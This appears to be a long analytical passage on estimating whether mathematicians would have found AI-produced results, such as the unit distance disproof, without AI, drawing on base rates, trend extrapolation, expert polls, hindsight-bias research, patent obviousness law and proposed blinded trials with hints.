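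∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *T* exp(−*rT*) exp(−*rt*) d*r* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

A problem that has been open for 80 years, as the unit distance conjecture had been in 2026, has an 80/100 chance of staying open for another 20 years. That leaves a 20% chance that it is solved within 20 years, and the chance that it is solved within 80 years is 50%. For the Riemann hypothesis, which was 167 years old, the chance of a human proof within 20 years would have been 11%.

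The starting assumption is generous, because treating all rates as equally likely gives most of the weight to very high ones. If rates instead vary between problems according to an exponential distribution with an average of 1% a year, the chance of staying open becomes (100 + *T*)/(100 + *T* + *t*), and the 80-year-old problem has a 10% chance of being solved within 20 years. The choice of assumption matters much more for a problem that is only five years old, which has an 80% chance under the first assumption and 16% under the second. So when a problem is young, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption.

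The formula also assumes that people keep working on the problem at the same pace. How quickly they solve it depends on how much they work on it, so effort is a better measure than years. If *E* is the past effort and *e* is the future effort, the chance of a solution is *e*/(*E* + *e*). The table gives both in years of work at the present pace, for a problem posed 80 years ago.

| What happened to the effort | Past effort *E* | Effort in the next 20 years *e* | Chance of a solution within 20 years |
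|---|---|---|---|
| It was steady and stays so | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| It grows by 2% a year throughout | 40 | 25 | 38% |
| It was almost nil until five years ago | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| It was steady but now falls by nine-tenths | 80 | 2 | 2% |
| It was steady but now rises fivefold | 80 | 100 | 56% |

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved had been neglected, so their age is weak evidence of their difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom credit Bloom's website with making the problems popular. Because of that burst of interest, a forecast based on the earlier record would have overestimated how long people would take to solve them, even without AI.

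A new tool raises the chance of success for the same effort, so eighty years of failures without it are little evidence of how soon people would succeed with it. If the rate was 0.2% a year and a new method raises it to 10%, the chance of a solution within 20 years is 86%, not 20%. One method can also settle several problems at once. Seven of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. They say a single insight could answer all seven, though that would surprise them. Counting such problems as separate pieces of evidence makes a study's estimates look more certain than they are.

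These methods are most useful for famous problems with a steady history of work, and even there they give only rough probabilities. An estimated 20% chance that people would have found the result within 20 years without the AI gives some support to the claim that the AI brought it forward by decades, but it also means there is a one-in-five chance that the claim is wrong.

### Extending the earlier trend

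If people had been improving a record for years, one can estimate from their earlier pace when they would have matched the AI's result. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured sudden advances in technology this way. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, an invention that raises it to 800 today represents 100 years of progress at the earlier pace. Since only five years have passed, the invention arrived 95 years early.

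People have made advances a century ahead of the trend without AI. AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found that 15 contained at least one jump of 100 years or more. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries current without resistance) by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress. AI Impacts had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps must be less common elsewhere. Large jumps that clearly broke with the earlier trend occurred about once per thousand years in each series. At that rate, people would have about a 2% chance of making one in a given series within 20 years.

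The number of years also depends on which period the analyst uses as the earlier trend. Before the new ceramic, the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. An advance of 57 degrees equals 140 years of progress at the old rate but ten at the new one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* leaves this choice to the analyst, who might start a trend in 1967 if progress was flat before then and steep afterwards.

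A problem that Erdős posed in 1931 shows how much the choice can matter. The problem is to find how small the largest of *n* positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two always work, and for *n* = 4 they are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least *c* × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, for some fixed positive *c*. The powers of two show that *c* can be no more than 0.5, and Tom Bohman later lowered this limit to 0.22002. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom report that, for every positive *c*, its construction makes the largest number smaller than *c* × 2<sup>*n*</sup> for suitable large *n*.

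People had therefore lowered the limit by 0.28 in 95 years, or about 0.003 a year. If they had continued at that rate, they would have reached zero in another 75 years. But the same record also fits a limit that halved every 80 years. At that pace, they would have needed about 360 years to reach 0.01 and would never have reached zero. Estimates of how long people would have taken to reach the theorem's result therefore range from 75 years to forever, and the old record does not show which is right.

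The AI's proof, in its current form, doesn't show how large *n* must be before its sets beat Bohman's, so in one respect the trend may not have moved at all. The calculation fails for the unit distance conjecture, because nobody had improved on the form of Erdős's bound since 1946. With a past rate of zero, any improvement would count as infinitely many years of progress, however easy it was to find.

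A trend is a better guide when many people have improved a record in small steps and the AI has added another step of the same kind. If the AI's result depends on a new idea, the trend shows how long people would have needed without that idea, but not how soon they would have had it.

### Asking experts for a date

Experts know things about a problem that you can't tell from its age, such as whether anyone has a promising approach. Their forecasts are most useful when made before anyone knows the answer, because hindsight can make a finished proof look easy.

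The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers three times on when someone will settle P versus NP. *The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reports the first poll, in which 79 people answered this question. Seventeen wrongly expected a solution before 2020, including Juris Hartmanis, a founder of the field, who said 2012, and László Lovász, who said 2017. Another respondent, Jeff Hirst, recalled telling a colleague in the mid-1980s that the problem would be solved by 1990 "for sure".

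This does not prove that the group was badly calibrated. Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. As a group, the 79 gave roughly a 22% chance to a solution before 2020, so it is not surprising that none came. The same is true of *New Scientist*'s 50%. To judge calibration, we would need forecasts for many problems whose outcomes are now known.

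The later polls suggest that the dates rest on little evidence. Gasarch compares all three polls in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. The share of respondents who expected a solution before 2100 was 62% in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019. The last increase amazed him because he had seen little or no progress between the last two polls. Peter Shor chose the 2050s but explained that nobody can see more than 30 years ahead, so he meant only that he didn't expect a solution sooner. Lance Fortnow said he would answer 50 years in the future whatever the year. His answer makes sense if the discovery rate is constant, and if 50 years is the median wait, that rate is 1.4% a year. This is close to the rate that Hisano and Sornette found, which suggests that an expert who sees no promising approach can do little better than the historical average.

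A date also depends on both how hard a problem is and how much attention people will give it. The mathematicians who contributed to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems for testing AI, guessed how long the mathematician best able to solve each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. This is closer to the assigned-expert reading. The guesses ranged from one to four weeks for some problems to three to ten years for others. At a constant rate, a 50% chance in one week means 36 successes per expert-year, and a 50% chance in ten years means 0.07, about 500 times fewer.

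The contributors generally stressed that their guesses might be no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks that guesses spread over such a large range still contain a little information. That is plausible for telling a month's work from a decade's, but not for telling three years' work from six. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, it is also very likely that at least 10% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, and no guess about solving time can be right for those problems.

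It will be hard to find out how good these guesses were. People solved one of the problems without AI while Epoch AI was still preparing the collection, but one case is very little evidence of calibration. In August 2026 Epoch AI recorded solutions to two well-known problems in the collection. One asked for a polynomial whose symmetries form a particular group, M<sub>23</sub>, and the other for a 668-by-668 table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Claude helped to find the table, and one of the people who found the polynomial said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Neither solution shows how long a mathematician would have needed without AI.

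Newer forecasts of when a problem will be solved may also assume help from AI. Ryan Krusinga, a respondent to the 2019 poll, already expected AI to help settle P versus NP. An expert who says "within ten years" today may mean that an AI will solve the problem by then. To estimate how long people would have taken, researchers should ask experts when people would solve the problem without help from AI, and record the answers before AI systems attempt it.

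### Problems that take an expert a day

Estimates are much better grounded when people have already done the work. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from the theoretical physics experts who had solved them, and estimated that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem.

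In these problems, a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. One of them concerns a black hole in a model universe with four dimensions, and an earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five. An author of that paper adapted his own calculation in about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern AI only a few other experts could have done it, and that they would have needed several days to reconstruct the old calculation and carry out the new one. So even for a routine problem, the estimate depends on the expert and on whether they already have the right notes and code.

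A day's work also does not guarantee a correct answer. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of Astra's solutions wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers were right in every such case. People can therefore need more time to reach the right answer than to reach their first one.

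Experts could clearly have solved all 50 problems without the AI, and if we assume an expert had been assigned to each one, the AI saved about a day per problem. But the contributors had chosen problems they could solve, and Chandra and colleagues had advised them to publish any important results instead of submitting them. Accurate time estimates for such calculations don't show that physicists could estimate how long it would take to develop a new theory.

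Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports a similar estimate by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked with AI on a large batch of problems. He thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas his team needed a day or two. Forty results at three months each would still take ten expert-years and require experts in many areas. An expert assigned to any one result could therefore have been able to reach it, even if nobody would ever have paid for the whole batch.

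Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, doubts that solving time is a good measure of difficulty. He told Epoch AI that the best students have about an hour and a half per problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that professional mathematicians would take longer over many of these problems because they would fiddle around and lack the motivation of a contest. An estimate in hours or years therefore depends on who is solving the problem and under what conditions, and an expert who leaves these out has said little about how hard the problem is.

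### Whether a very long proof was out of reach

Some AI results are so large that they seem to need no forecast. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean code and a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which Alpöge says passed 250,000 pages. A mathematician who wrote five pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 200 years just to write down the prose version. Almost certainly, no person would have produced this proof unaided.

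But much of the length may have little to do with how hard the idea was. The first theorem in Claude's written version begins with the fact that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that when Lean's library lacks a standard result, an AI has to prove it again. This probably added a lot to the length, because the proof uses so much existing mathematics. According to Torres, Terence Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on much of the Langlands programme, a large network of results and conjectures that connects number theory with other fields.

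Alpöge says he may have built many strange and inefficient choices into the argument. He expects it to be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and short arguments to follow fairly quickly. If he is right, the 250,000-page argument is far longer than it needs to be. Length alone would show that people could not have proved the hypothesis only if every proof were extremely long, and nobody has shown anything like that. Masullo's 940-page draft is far shorter, but it is not yet a proof.

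A short version of the proof would not show that people could have reached the idea without the AI either, because whoever finds it will have had the long proof to start from. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to distil and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. That would measure how long people take to understand the proof, but they might have taken much more or less time to find another one.

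People can also miss a short answer for decades. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns when polynomial formulas can be reversed by other polynomial formulas. In July 2026, 87 years later, Alpöge announced an explicit counterexample that Claude had found. According to Fortune (2026), mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

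## Expert judgement after the fact and the patent test of obviousness

Anyone who has checked an answer as short as Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can easily believe that somebody would soon have found it anyway. Most claims about whether people would have reached an AI's result without the AI rest on similar judgements, made by experts who have already read the result. These experts may know a great deal about the problem, but they can no longer consider it without knowing the answer.

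### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a result more obvious or predictable after learning it. The classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 psychology paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, but each group was told a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

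Students who had not read that sentence gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to the students who had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points.

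The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while students who knew no outcome rated it at 4.3. Earlier papers may likewise seem more important to an expert who has just seen an AI's proof use them.

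Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they had not known it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the reported outcome gained 8.7 points. This task most resembles that of an expert who has to say what colleagues would have done without the AI.

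On average, telling students an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. With the same shift, a mathematician who would have given people a 10% chance of finding a certain proof within ten years would put the chance at about 18% after reading the proof. But students reading about a distant war are a poor model for mathematicians, and Fischhoff's results haven't always replicated. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt, with 890 participants, and two failures. Hindsight bias in general has broader support, including a review of more than 120 studies that the law professor Gregory Mandel cites in *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016).

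Mandel also describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes. The tappers expected listeners to recognise half of the tunes, but the listeners recognised 3%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and could not imagine the tapping without it. A mathematician who has learned a proof has much the same difficulty imagining the problem without the proof.

Discussing the unit distance proof in the paper by Alon and colleagues, Jacob Tsimerman warned that it is "always tempting to look at a completed proof and declare it obvious". His opinion is especially useful because he had tried the problem himself, so he could remember how it looked without the answer.

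People can also misremember their own predictions. In a study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated how likely various events were on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. A written record from before the result is therefore better evidence than an expert's memory.

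One such record exists for the unit distance conjecture. On 16 April 2026, about a month before the announcement, Thomas Bloom listed the conjecture among his top ten Erdős problems, as an example of a natural question that had resisted proof for decades. He was very surprised to hear that an AI had settled it, slightly less surprised when he learned that it had found a counterexample, and less again when he saw how the construction generalised Erdős's grid. Some of that change may be hindsight, but some is reasonable, because a counterexample can be easier to find than a proof, and Bloom did not know in April which was possible.

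### Awe and interest

Experts can also overrate an idea because they don't know the method. Noga Alon, who knew the unit distance problem well, described the number theory in the disproof as fairly sophisticated. Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory, soon convinced himself that the solution was correct and called it "quite clever and natural". A fair assessment needs both kinds of expert, because those who know the problem may overestimate the difficulty of an unfamiliar tool, and those who know the tool may underestimate how hard it was to think of using it there.

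Timothy Gowers formed his first opinion of the result without seeing any of the mathematics. He misheard the news and thought that the AI had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening adjusting his view of the world and wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

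His relief also shows that mathematicians have something at stake. Some would like to think that people could have found the proof, and those who tried and failed may prefer to think that nobody could. An AI company gains if the public believes its model did something no human could, while a competitor gains if the result looks routine. Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight. One example is Sébastien Bubeck's remark that OpenAI's model had not invented anything fundamentally new, because OpenAI, his employer, would have gained more from the opposite claim.

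### How US patent law asks the question

Patent examiners and judges routinely decide whether someone else could easily have made an invention. Under section 103 of the US Patent Act (35 U.S.C. 103), an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given the prior art (roughly, what was already publicly known). Karshtedt (2023), in *Nonobviousness*, explains that the test applies to the state of the field on the date of the patent application, but that people usually apply it long afterwards, when hindsight may distort their judgement. According to Mandel, neither Congress nor the courts have ever defined "obvious".

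The Supreme Court set out the procedure in 1966. As UNCTAD's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (2020) summarises it, a court must establish three things:

1. what the prior art contained;
2. how the invention differs from it;
3. what level of skill is ordinary in the field.

The court then decides whether a person with that skill would have found the difference obvious. It may also look at secondary considerations, such as commercial success, a long-felt need and failed attempts by others.

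The U.S. Supreme Court case *Graham v. John Deere Co.* concerned a plough whose shank could flex when it hit a rock. The judges reasoned that a skilled person who knew that more flexing would help "would immediately see that the thing to do was what Graham did". But the idea that the plough worked better because of the flexing came from Graham's lawyer during the litigation. The judges therefore gave their imagined skilled person a hint that people do not seem to have had when the plough was invented, even though they warned against hindsight in the same opinion.

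The appeals court for patents later tried to prevent such reasoning with a stricter rule. Under this rule, the Congressional Research Service explains, a combination of known parts was obvious only if something in the prior art, the problem or the knowledge of the field had suggested combining them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected rigid use of the rule in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute over an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor. An earlier patent described an adjustable pedal with a fixed pivot, and other documents indicated that a fixed pivot was the ideal place for a sensor. The earlier patent had addressed a different problem, but the Court thought a skilled person would still have used it, because such a person has "ordinary creativity" and is "not an automaton" (quoted in *Nonobviousness in the Twenty-First Century*).

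Courts must still identify a reason that would have prompted a skilled person to make the combination, according to *Obviousness (Sec. 103)*, a digest of the cases by the law firm Klarquist. Whether a skilled person had such a reason is a good question to ask about an AI's idea too, because it is more specific than whether the idea looks natural, and experts can answer it from documents that predate the AI's result.

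### What the outward signs would count for

A *long-felt need* shows that people had a reason to look for an answer. It only suggests that an AI's idea was hard to reach if people did look while the parts of the idea were available. The *failure of others* is better evidence because it shows that people tried, but an attempt counts only if it could have led to the answer.

Earlier work *teaches away* from an idea when it would have discouraged a skilled person from trying it. In KSR, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of the inventor Adams, whose battery used electrodes that earlier publications had described as risky. The Court said that success against such advice is more likely to be non-obvious. When an AI succeeds with an idea of this kind, the advice helps explain why people were not working on it, which supports the actual-effort reading of "out of reach". It does not show that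 experts would have failed if told to ignore the advice.

*Expert scepticism* also helped Adams, since well-known experts had not believed in his battery. Experts who reject an AI's idea when they first see it would probably have rejected it from a colleague too. But they may be doubting the AI rather than the idea. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that AI systems have often claimed proofs that were wrong, so a mathematician can sensibly distrust a new AI proof without finding its main idea strange.

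*Near-simultaneous invention*, by contrast, is evidence that an idea was obvious. If a second person had the same idea at about the same time, independently and without AI, experts could almost certainly have reached it without the AI. The lack of a second inventor shows very little, because few research projects have a rival close behind. *Commercial success* would correspond to wide adoption of the AI's idea, which shows that the idea is useful but not that it was hard to find.

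US law does not allow patents on theorems, but one can still apply the signs to the unit distance disproof.

| Sign | Evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Long-felt need | Erdős asked the question in 1946 and offered money for an answer from 1982 | Moderate, because many people thought about it |
| Failure of others | Nobody settled it in 80 years | Weak, because few people looked for a counterexample |
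| Teaching away | Erdős often said that he believed the conjecture, and fixed number fields gave no improvement | Strong for what people would have done unprompted |
| Expert scepticism | Most experts probably believed the conjecture | Little beyond the previous sign |
| Near-simultaneous invention | No known human disproof from about the same time | Almost none |

Three of the first four signs (the failures, the discouraging advice and the scepticism) arose largely because people thought the conjecture was true, though a lawyer could present all four as separate arguments that the disproof was not obvious. Suppose the odds that the idea was out of reach start even, and each sign alone triples them. Four independent signs would raise the probability to 81/82, or about 99%. If three of them count as one, it is 9/10. The signs are also weak evidence about whether experts told to look for a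 counterexample could have reached the idea.

### Mandel's experiments on obviousness

Mandel tested how well people can answer the legal question when they know the invention. He based his cases on real patents that had ended up in court. Mock jurors read about the field, the existing products and the problem that an inventor was trying to solve. In one case the inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without personal instruction, and the solution was a ball with the finger positions marked on it. In the other, the inventor made a fishing lure taste salty by adding salt to the plastic. Some participants read only the background, and others read one more sentence that revealed the invention. Mandel gives the shares who considered the invention obvious:

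| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 34% | 71% |
| Fishing lure | 23% | 54% |

Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, found that explicitly warning jurors about hindsight did not reduce the bias. The warnings came from model instructions for real juries, according to Zura (2006), in *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?*. Zura also reports that participants who knew the invention and called it obvious were more confident than participants who judged without knowing it. An expert's confidence that people would have found an AI's idea may therefore come partly from having seen it.

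Mandel's *Patently Non-Obvious II* (2007) found that the three-part legal procedure from 1966 did not solve the problem of hindsight. The results did not show that the appeals court's stricter rule reduced hindsight either. Critics had feared that the stricter rule would make jurors call too many inventions non-obvious, but it did not.

These experiments leave some doubt about how much of the difference is error. The two groups answered slightly different questions, because people who hadn't seen the invention could judge only whether some solution would be obvious, not whether this one would. The participants also weren't engineers. Somebody who knows little about a field may overestimate how hard a problem is for experts, and seeing the answer may correct that mistake. Seeing an AI's proof is less likely to improve a number theorist's judgement in this way, because she already knows her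 field. But the differences of 31 and 37 points came from mock jurors with a page of background, so we can't subtract them from her opinion to remove the hindsight.

Technical training offers only limited protection against hindsight. When Mandel later compared real decisions by the patent office and the courts, he found no sign that technically trained judges were better at taking the viewpoint of a skilled person, and only slight evidence that they suffered less from hindsight. Similar decision-makers also disagreed strikingly often. He recommends splitting the decision in two, so that people settle part of it before they learn what the invention is. An AI company could similarly collect experts' opinions on a problem before it announces that its model has solved it.

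### Non-obvious is not the same as out of reach

Even a perfect judgement of obviousness would not show whether experts could have reached an idea without AI. The US patent office has granted millions of patents, each supposedly for something that was not obvious, and people made nearly all of those inventions without modern AI. The legal test concerns a person of ordinary skill, whereas a claim that nobody would have found an idea has to hold for the best experts, individually and collectively.

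A large field can be likely to find an idea that isn't obvious to any of its members. If 1,000 people work independently in a field and each has a one-in-200 chance of finding an idea within ten years, it would be odd to call the idea obvious to any of them. Yet the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99%. Patent obviousness also concerns a particular date, while the claim that people could have reached an AI's idea without the AI covers the years in which they would have gone on working.

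An idea can also be legally obvious even if nobody would have found it. Patent law assumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, but real researchers have read only a small part of it, which is why they missed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome that Don Swanson found. A finding of obviousness is therefore good evidence that a well-informed expert assigned to the problem could have reached the idea, but weaker evidence that anyone would have reached it with the effort people were actually making.

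The purpose of the obviousness rule is closer to the question about AI than the rule itself is. In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court said the aim was to identify inventions that people would not have devised or disclosed "but for the inducement of a patent". This is also a counterfactual, but it concerns what the inventor would have done without the prospect of a patent. Judging an AI's contribution means working out what other people would have done without the AI, given the rewards they already had. Courts also seldom decide cases by asking directly what would have happened without a patent.

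### A skilled person who uses AI

Patent law may soon be even less useful for this purpose, because its imaginary skilled person uses the normal tools of the field, and AI is becoming one of them. Abbott points out in *Everything Is Obvious* that the more creative and better informed this person is, the more inventions count as obvious. He argues that once inventive machines are the usual way of doing research, the test should reflect what is obvious to them. If everything eventually becomes obvious to them, patents as we know them would end.

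Haque, Rose and DeSetto (2024), in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI*, also want the standard to change as systems like GPT-4 become ubiquitous, because solutions that anybody can get from such a system are less innovative. The question was still open in 2024, when the US patent office asked the public how AI should affect the assumed abilities of the skilled person. Any answer would also have to specify which AI system the skilled person is assumed to have. For example, the unit distance disproof might have been obvious to a person with OpenAI's internal model but not to a person with GPT-5.5, which needed a hint.

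The verdict can depend on whether the court assumes that ordinary practitioners use AI. If 5% of ordinary engineers would solve a problem by themselves and 80% would solve it with a widely used model, the solution is probably non-obvious under a standard that assumes no AI and obvious under one that assumes its use. A future court that assumes AI use and calls an AI's idea obvious may mean only that another AI would have suggested it. If it finds an idea non-obvious even to people with AI, that would give stronger evidence than today's verdicts do that ordinary practitioners could not easily have reached it alone, though a few exceptional ones might still have done so.

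## Experiments with experts who have not seen the answer

Experts can't forget an AI's proof after reading it, so a more direct test is to give the problem to experts who haven't read the proof. If they solve it, that shows people could have solved it without the AI. If they fail, the experimenters can give them a hint and see whether that is enough. Such experiments would come closest to observing what would have happened without the AI, but they would mainly test the assigned-expert reading, because somebody has to ask the experts to try.

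### Measuring difficulty in hints

Timothy Gowers has suggested a measure of difficulty that suits an experiment like this. He calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts" in his comments for Alon and colleagues on the unit distance proof. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By analogy, Gowers takes the difficulty of a proof to be the length of the shortest sequence of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. What the experts already know doesn't add to the difficulty, because the hints can leave it out.

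He measures length in bits, and *k* bits pick out one possibility from 2<sup>*k*</sup>. This creates a problem, because an expert can do without a *k*-bit hint by trying all 2<sup>*k*</sup> sequences in turn. With unlimited time, experts would never need a hint, and every proof would have a difficulty of zero. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to something like

2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t*

where *t* is the time that experts need to reconstruct the proof once they have the hint. The 2<sup>*k*</sup> term is roughly what it would cost to find the hint by trial. Without it, a longer hint would always look better, until the hint was the proof itself.

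Suppose an expert would need 5,000 days to find a certain proof with no hint, and less with longer hints:

| Bits of hint *k* | Possible hints 2<sup>*k*</sup> | Days needed with the right hint *t* | 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t* | 20 × 2<sup>*k*</sup> + *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 | 5,020 |
| 3 | 8 | 600 | 608 | 760 |
| 6 | 64 | 90 | 154 | 1,370 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 15 | 1,039 | 20,495 |

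The difficulty is the smallest total, which is 154 with a six-bit hint. The last column addresses Gowers's own objection that his formula leaves out the time experts spend exploring false hints. If they need 20 days instead of one to recognise a false hint, the smallest total rises to 760 and the best hint has only three bits. So the difficulty of a proof depends heavily on how quickly experts can recognise false hints.

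### Hints for the unit distance proof

Gowers lists three hints that might have led an expert to the unit distance proof:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalise it.
3. Use a sequence of number fields whose degree increases, and keep the primes below a fixed size.

Gowers imagines a "hint book" that gives the shortest codes to the most widely useful advice. The first hint might then take a single bit, to distinguish it from "look for a proof". But he thinks it should count for more, because it would have surprised most experts. He had been confident that the unit distance conjecture was true. It implied the answer to a related question of Erdős's, about how few different distances *n* points can have. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had already proved that answer, so he expected someone to prove the conjecture too. One standard measure of surprise is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*q*)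 bits, where *q* is the probability the expert gave to what happened. If an expert thought there was a 5% chance that the conjecture was false, the first hint would count for 4.3 bits.

Gowers thinks the second hint would have let a mathematician get well into the proof, because it is natural to treat the points of Erdős's grid as Gaussian integers and then try other number systems. Will Sawin, who suggested the third hint, thought it would have helped a great deal but would probably not have reduced the rest of the proof to an exercise. For results already in the literature, experts would need no hint, or only the advice to look them up.

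Gowers's impression is that the whole sequence is fairly short. He suspects that Guth and Katz's proof would need a much longer one, because it relied on several surprising ideas that had no obvious connection to the problem. He says he is "speculating wildly" and gives no bit count for either proof.

Even a short sequence can be very hard to find. Suppose the first hint identifies the right choice among 20, the second among 16 and the third among 1,000. Together the hints come to only about 18 bits. If an expert can tell after each step whether she has chosen correctly, she has to try at most 1,036 choices, which would take about four years at one per working day. If she sees no progress until all three are right, there are 320,000 combinations, and trying them all at the same rate would take more than 1,200 years. The unit distance problem was closer to the second case, because fixed number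 fields never improved on Erdős's bound.

A proof's measured difficulty in bits also depends on which experts are tested. A number theorist who knows about towers of fields might need only the first hint, while a geometer might need all three. Gowers mentions motivation as another problem, since an eager expert may need fewer hints than a reluctant one.

### A trial with a sealed result

To turn the measure into an experiment, an AI company would have to keep a new result secret for a while. The organisers of the trial would then:

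1. publish an encrypted copy of the result, so that nobody could change it later, and announce when they would release the key;
2. ask a few experts who had read the result to write a hint sequence, from the most general hint to the most specific;
3. recruit experts who had not seen the result, and give them the bare problem;
4. give the next hint to teams that had not succeeded after a fixed amount of work;
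5. record which teams succeeded, when, after which hint, and which approaches they tried and dropped.

The organisers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as the same idea. A team that proves the theorem another way shows that people could have reached the result, but not that they would have thought of the AI's construction.

By the time teams receive the third hint, they have also worked longer on the problem, so a late success may be due to the extra time rather than the hint. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving each hint to a random selection of teams while the others continue without it.

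Giving teams hints can show that an idea is within reach even when every team fails without them. Suppose 12 of 30 teams (40%) succeed when told to look for a counterexample, but only one team in 20 would seriously look for one unprompted. A team without the hint then has a 2% chance of success. The chance that 30 such teams all fail is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or 55%, so a trial without hints would probably have had no successes. With hints, the organisers learn that the problem is quite easy for anyone who starts in the right direction, and that few people do. Melanie Matchett Wood made nearly the same two claims about the unit distance conjecture.

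### Asking the question gives something away

Experts can infer something even from a problem given without hints. Mathematicians paid to work on a conjecture for a month will guess that there is something to find. If the organisers say that an AI has solved it, the experts will also know that the problem isn't hopeless and will persist with approaches they would otherwise have dropped. If the organisers add that the conjecture is false, they have given Gowers's first hint.

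One remedy is to hide the sealed problem among, say, 19 similar problems that are still open, and let the teams divide their time as they like. This would also show how much attention they choose to give it. A second group of teams could be told that the problem has been solved, and a third could also be told which way it was resolved. Comparing the groups would measure how much each piece of information helps. The experiment would take many expert hours, because the teams with 20 problems might spend only a twentieth of their time on the sealed one.

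Real announcements can't provide this measurement. The Komlós conjecture says that, for any list of vectors each of length at most one, every vector can be given a plus or minus sign so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant, however long the list. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that after Guo, Fang and Lu released the first proof, a flurry of work followed, including an elementary proof and an algorithmic one. Knowing that the conjecture was true may have encouraged this work, but the later researchers could also read the first proof, and AI helped with at least one improvement.

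The choice of experts can also reveal the answer, as it would have for the group that Wood imagined. Someone who knows only the problem could choose half the teams, and someone who has read the solution could choose the other half. If only the teams chosen by the person who had read the solution succeeded, the main difficulty would be knowing which experts to ask.

### What failure would show

If one team solves the bare problem without help, the idea was within reach of assigned experts. Failure is much harder to interpret. Suppose that 30 independent teams try a problem and none succeeds. If each had a chance *p* of success, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>. That falls to 5% when

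*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/30</sup> ≈ 0.095

so the 95% upper limit on a team's chance of success is still about 10%.

Suppose each team had three members who worked full time for four weeks. The 30 teams then put in 360 person-weeks, or about seven expert-years. In the first section's model, the upper limit on the chance of success per expert-year is about 3/7, or 0.43. At that rate, a field with 20 full-time experts would find the answer in six weeks on average. The 30 failures are therefore compatible with a problem that a small field would solve within weeks of starting work on it.

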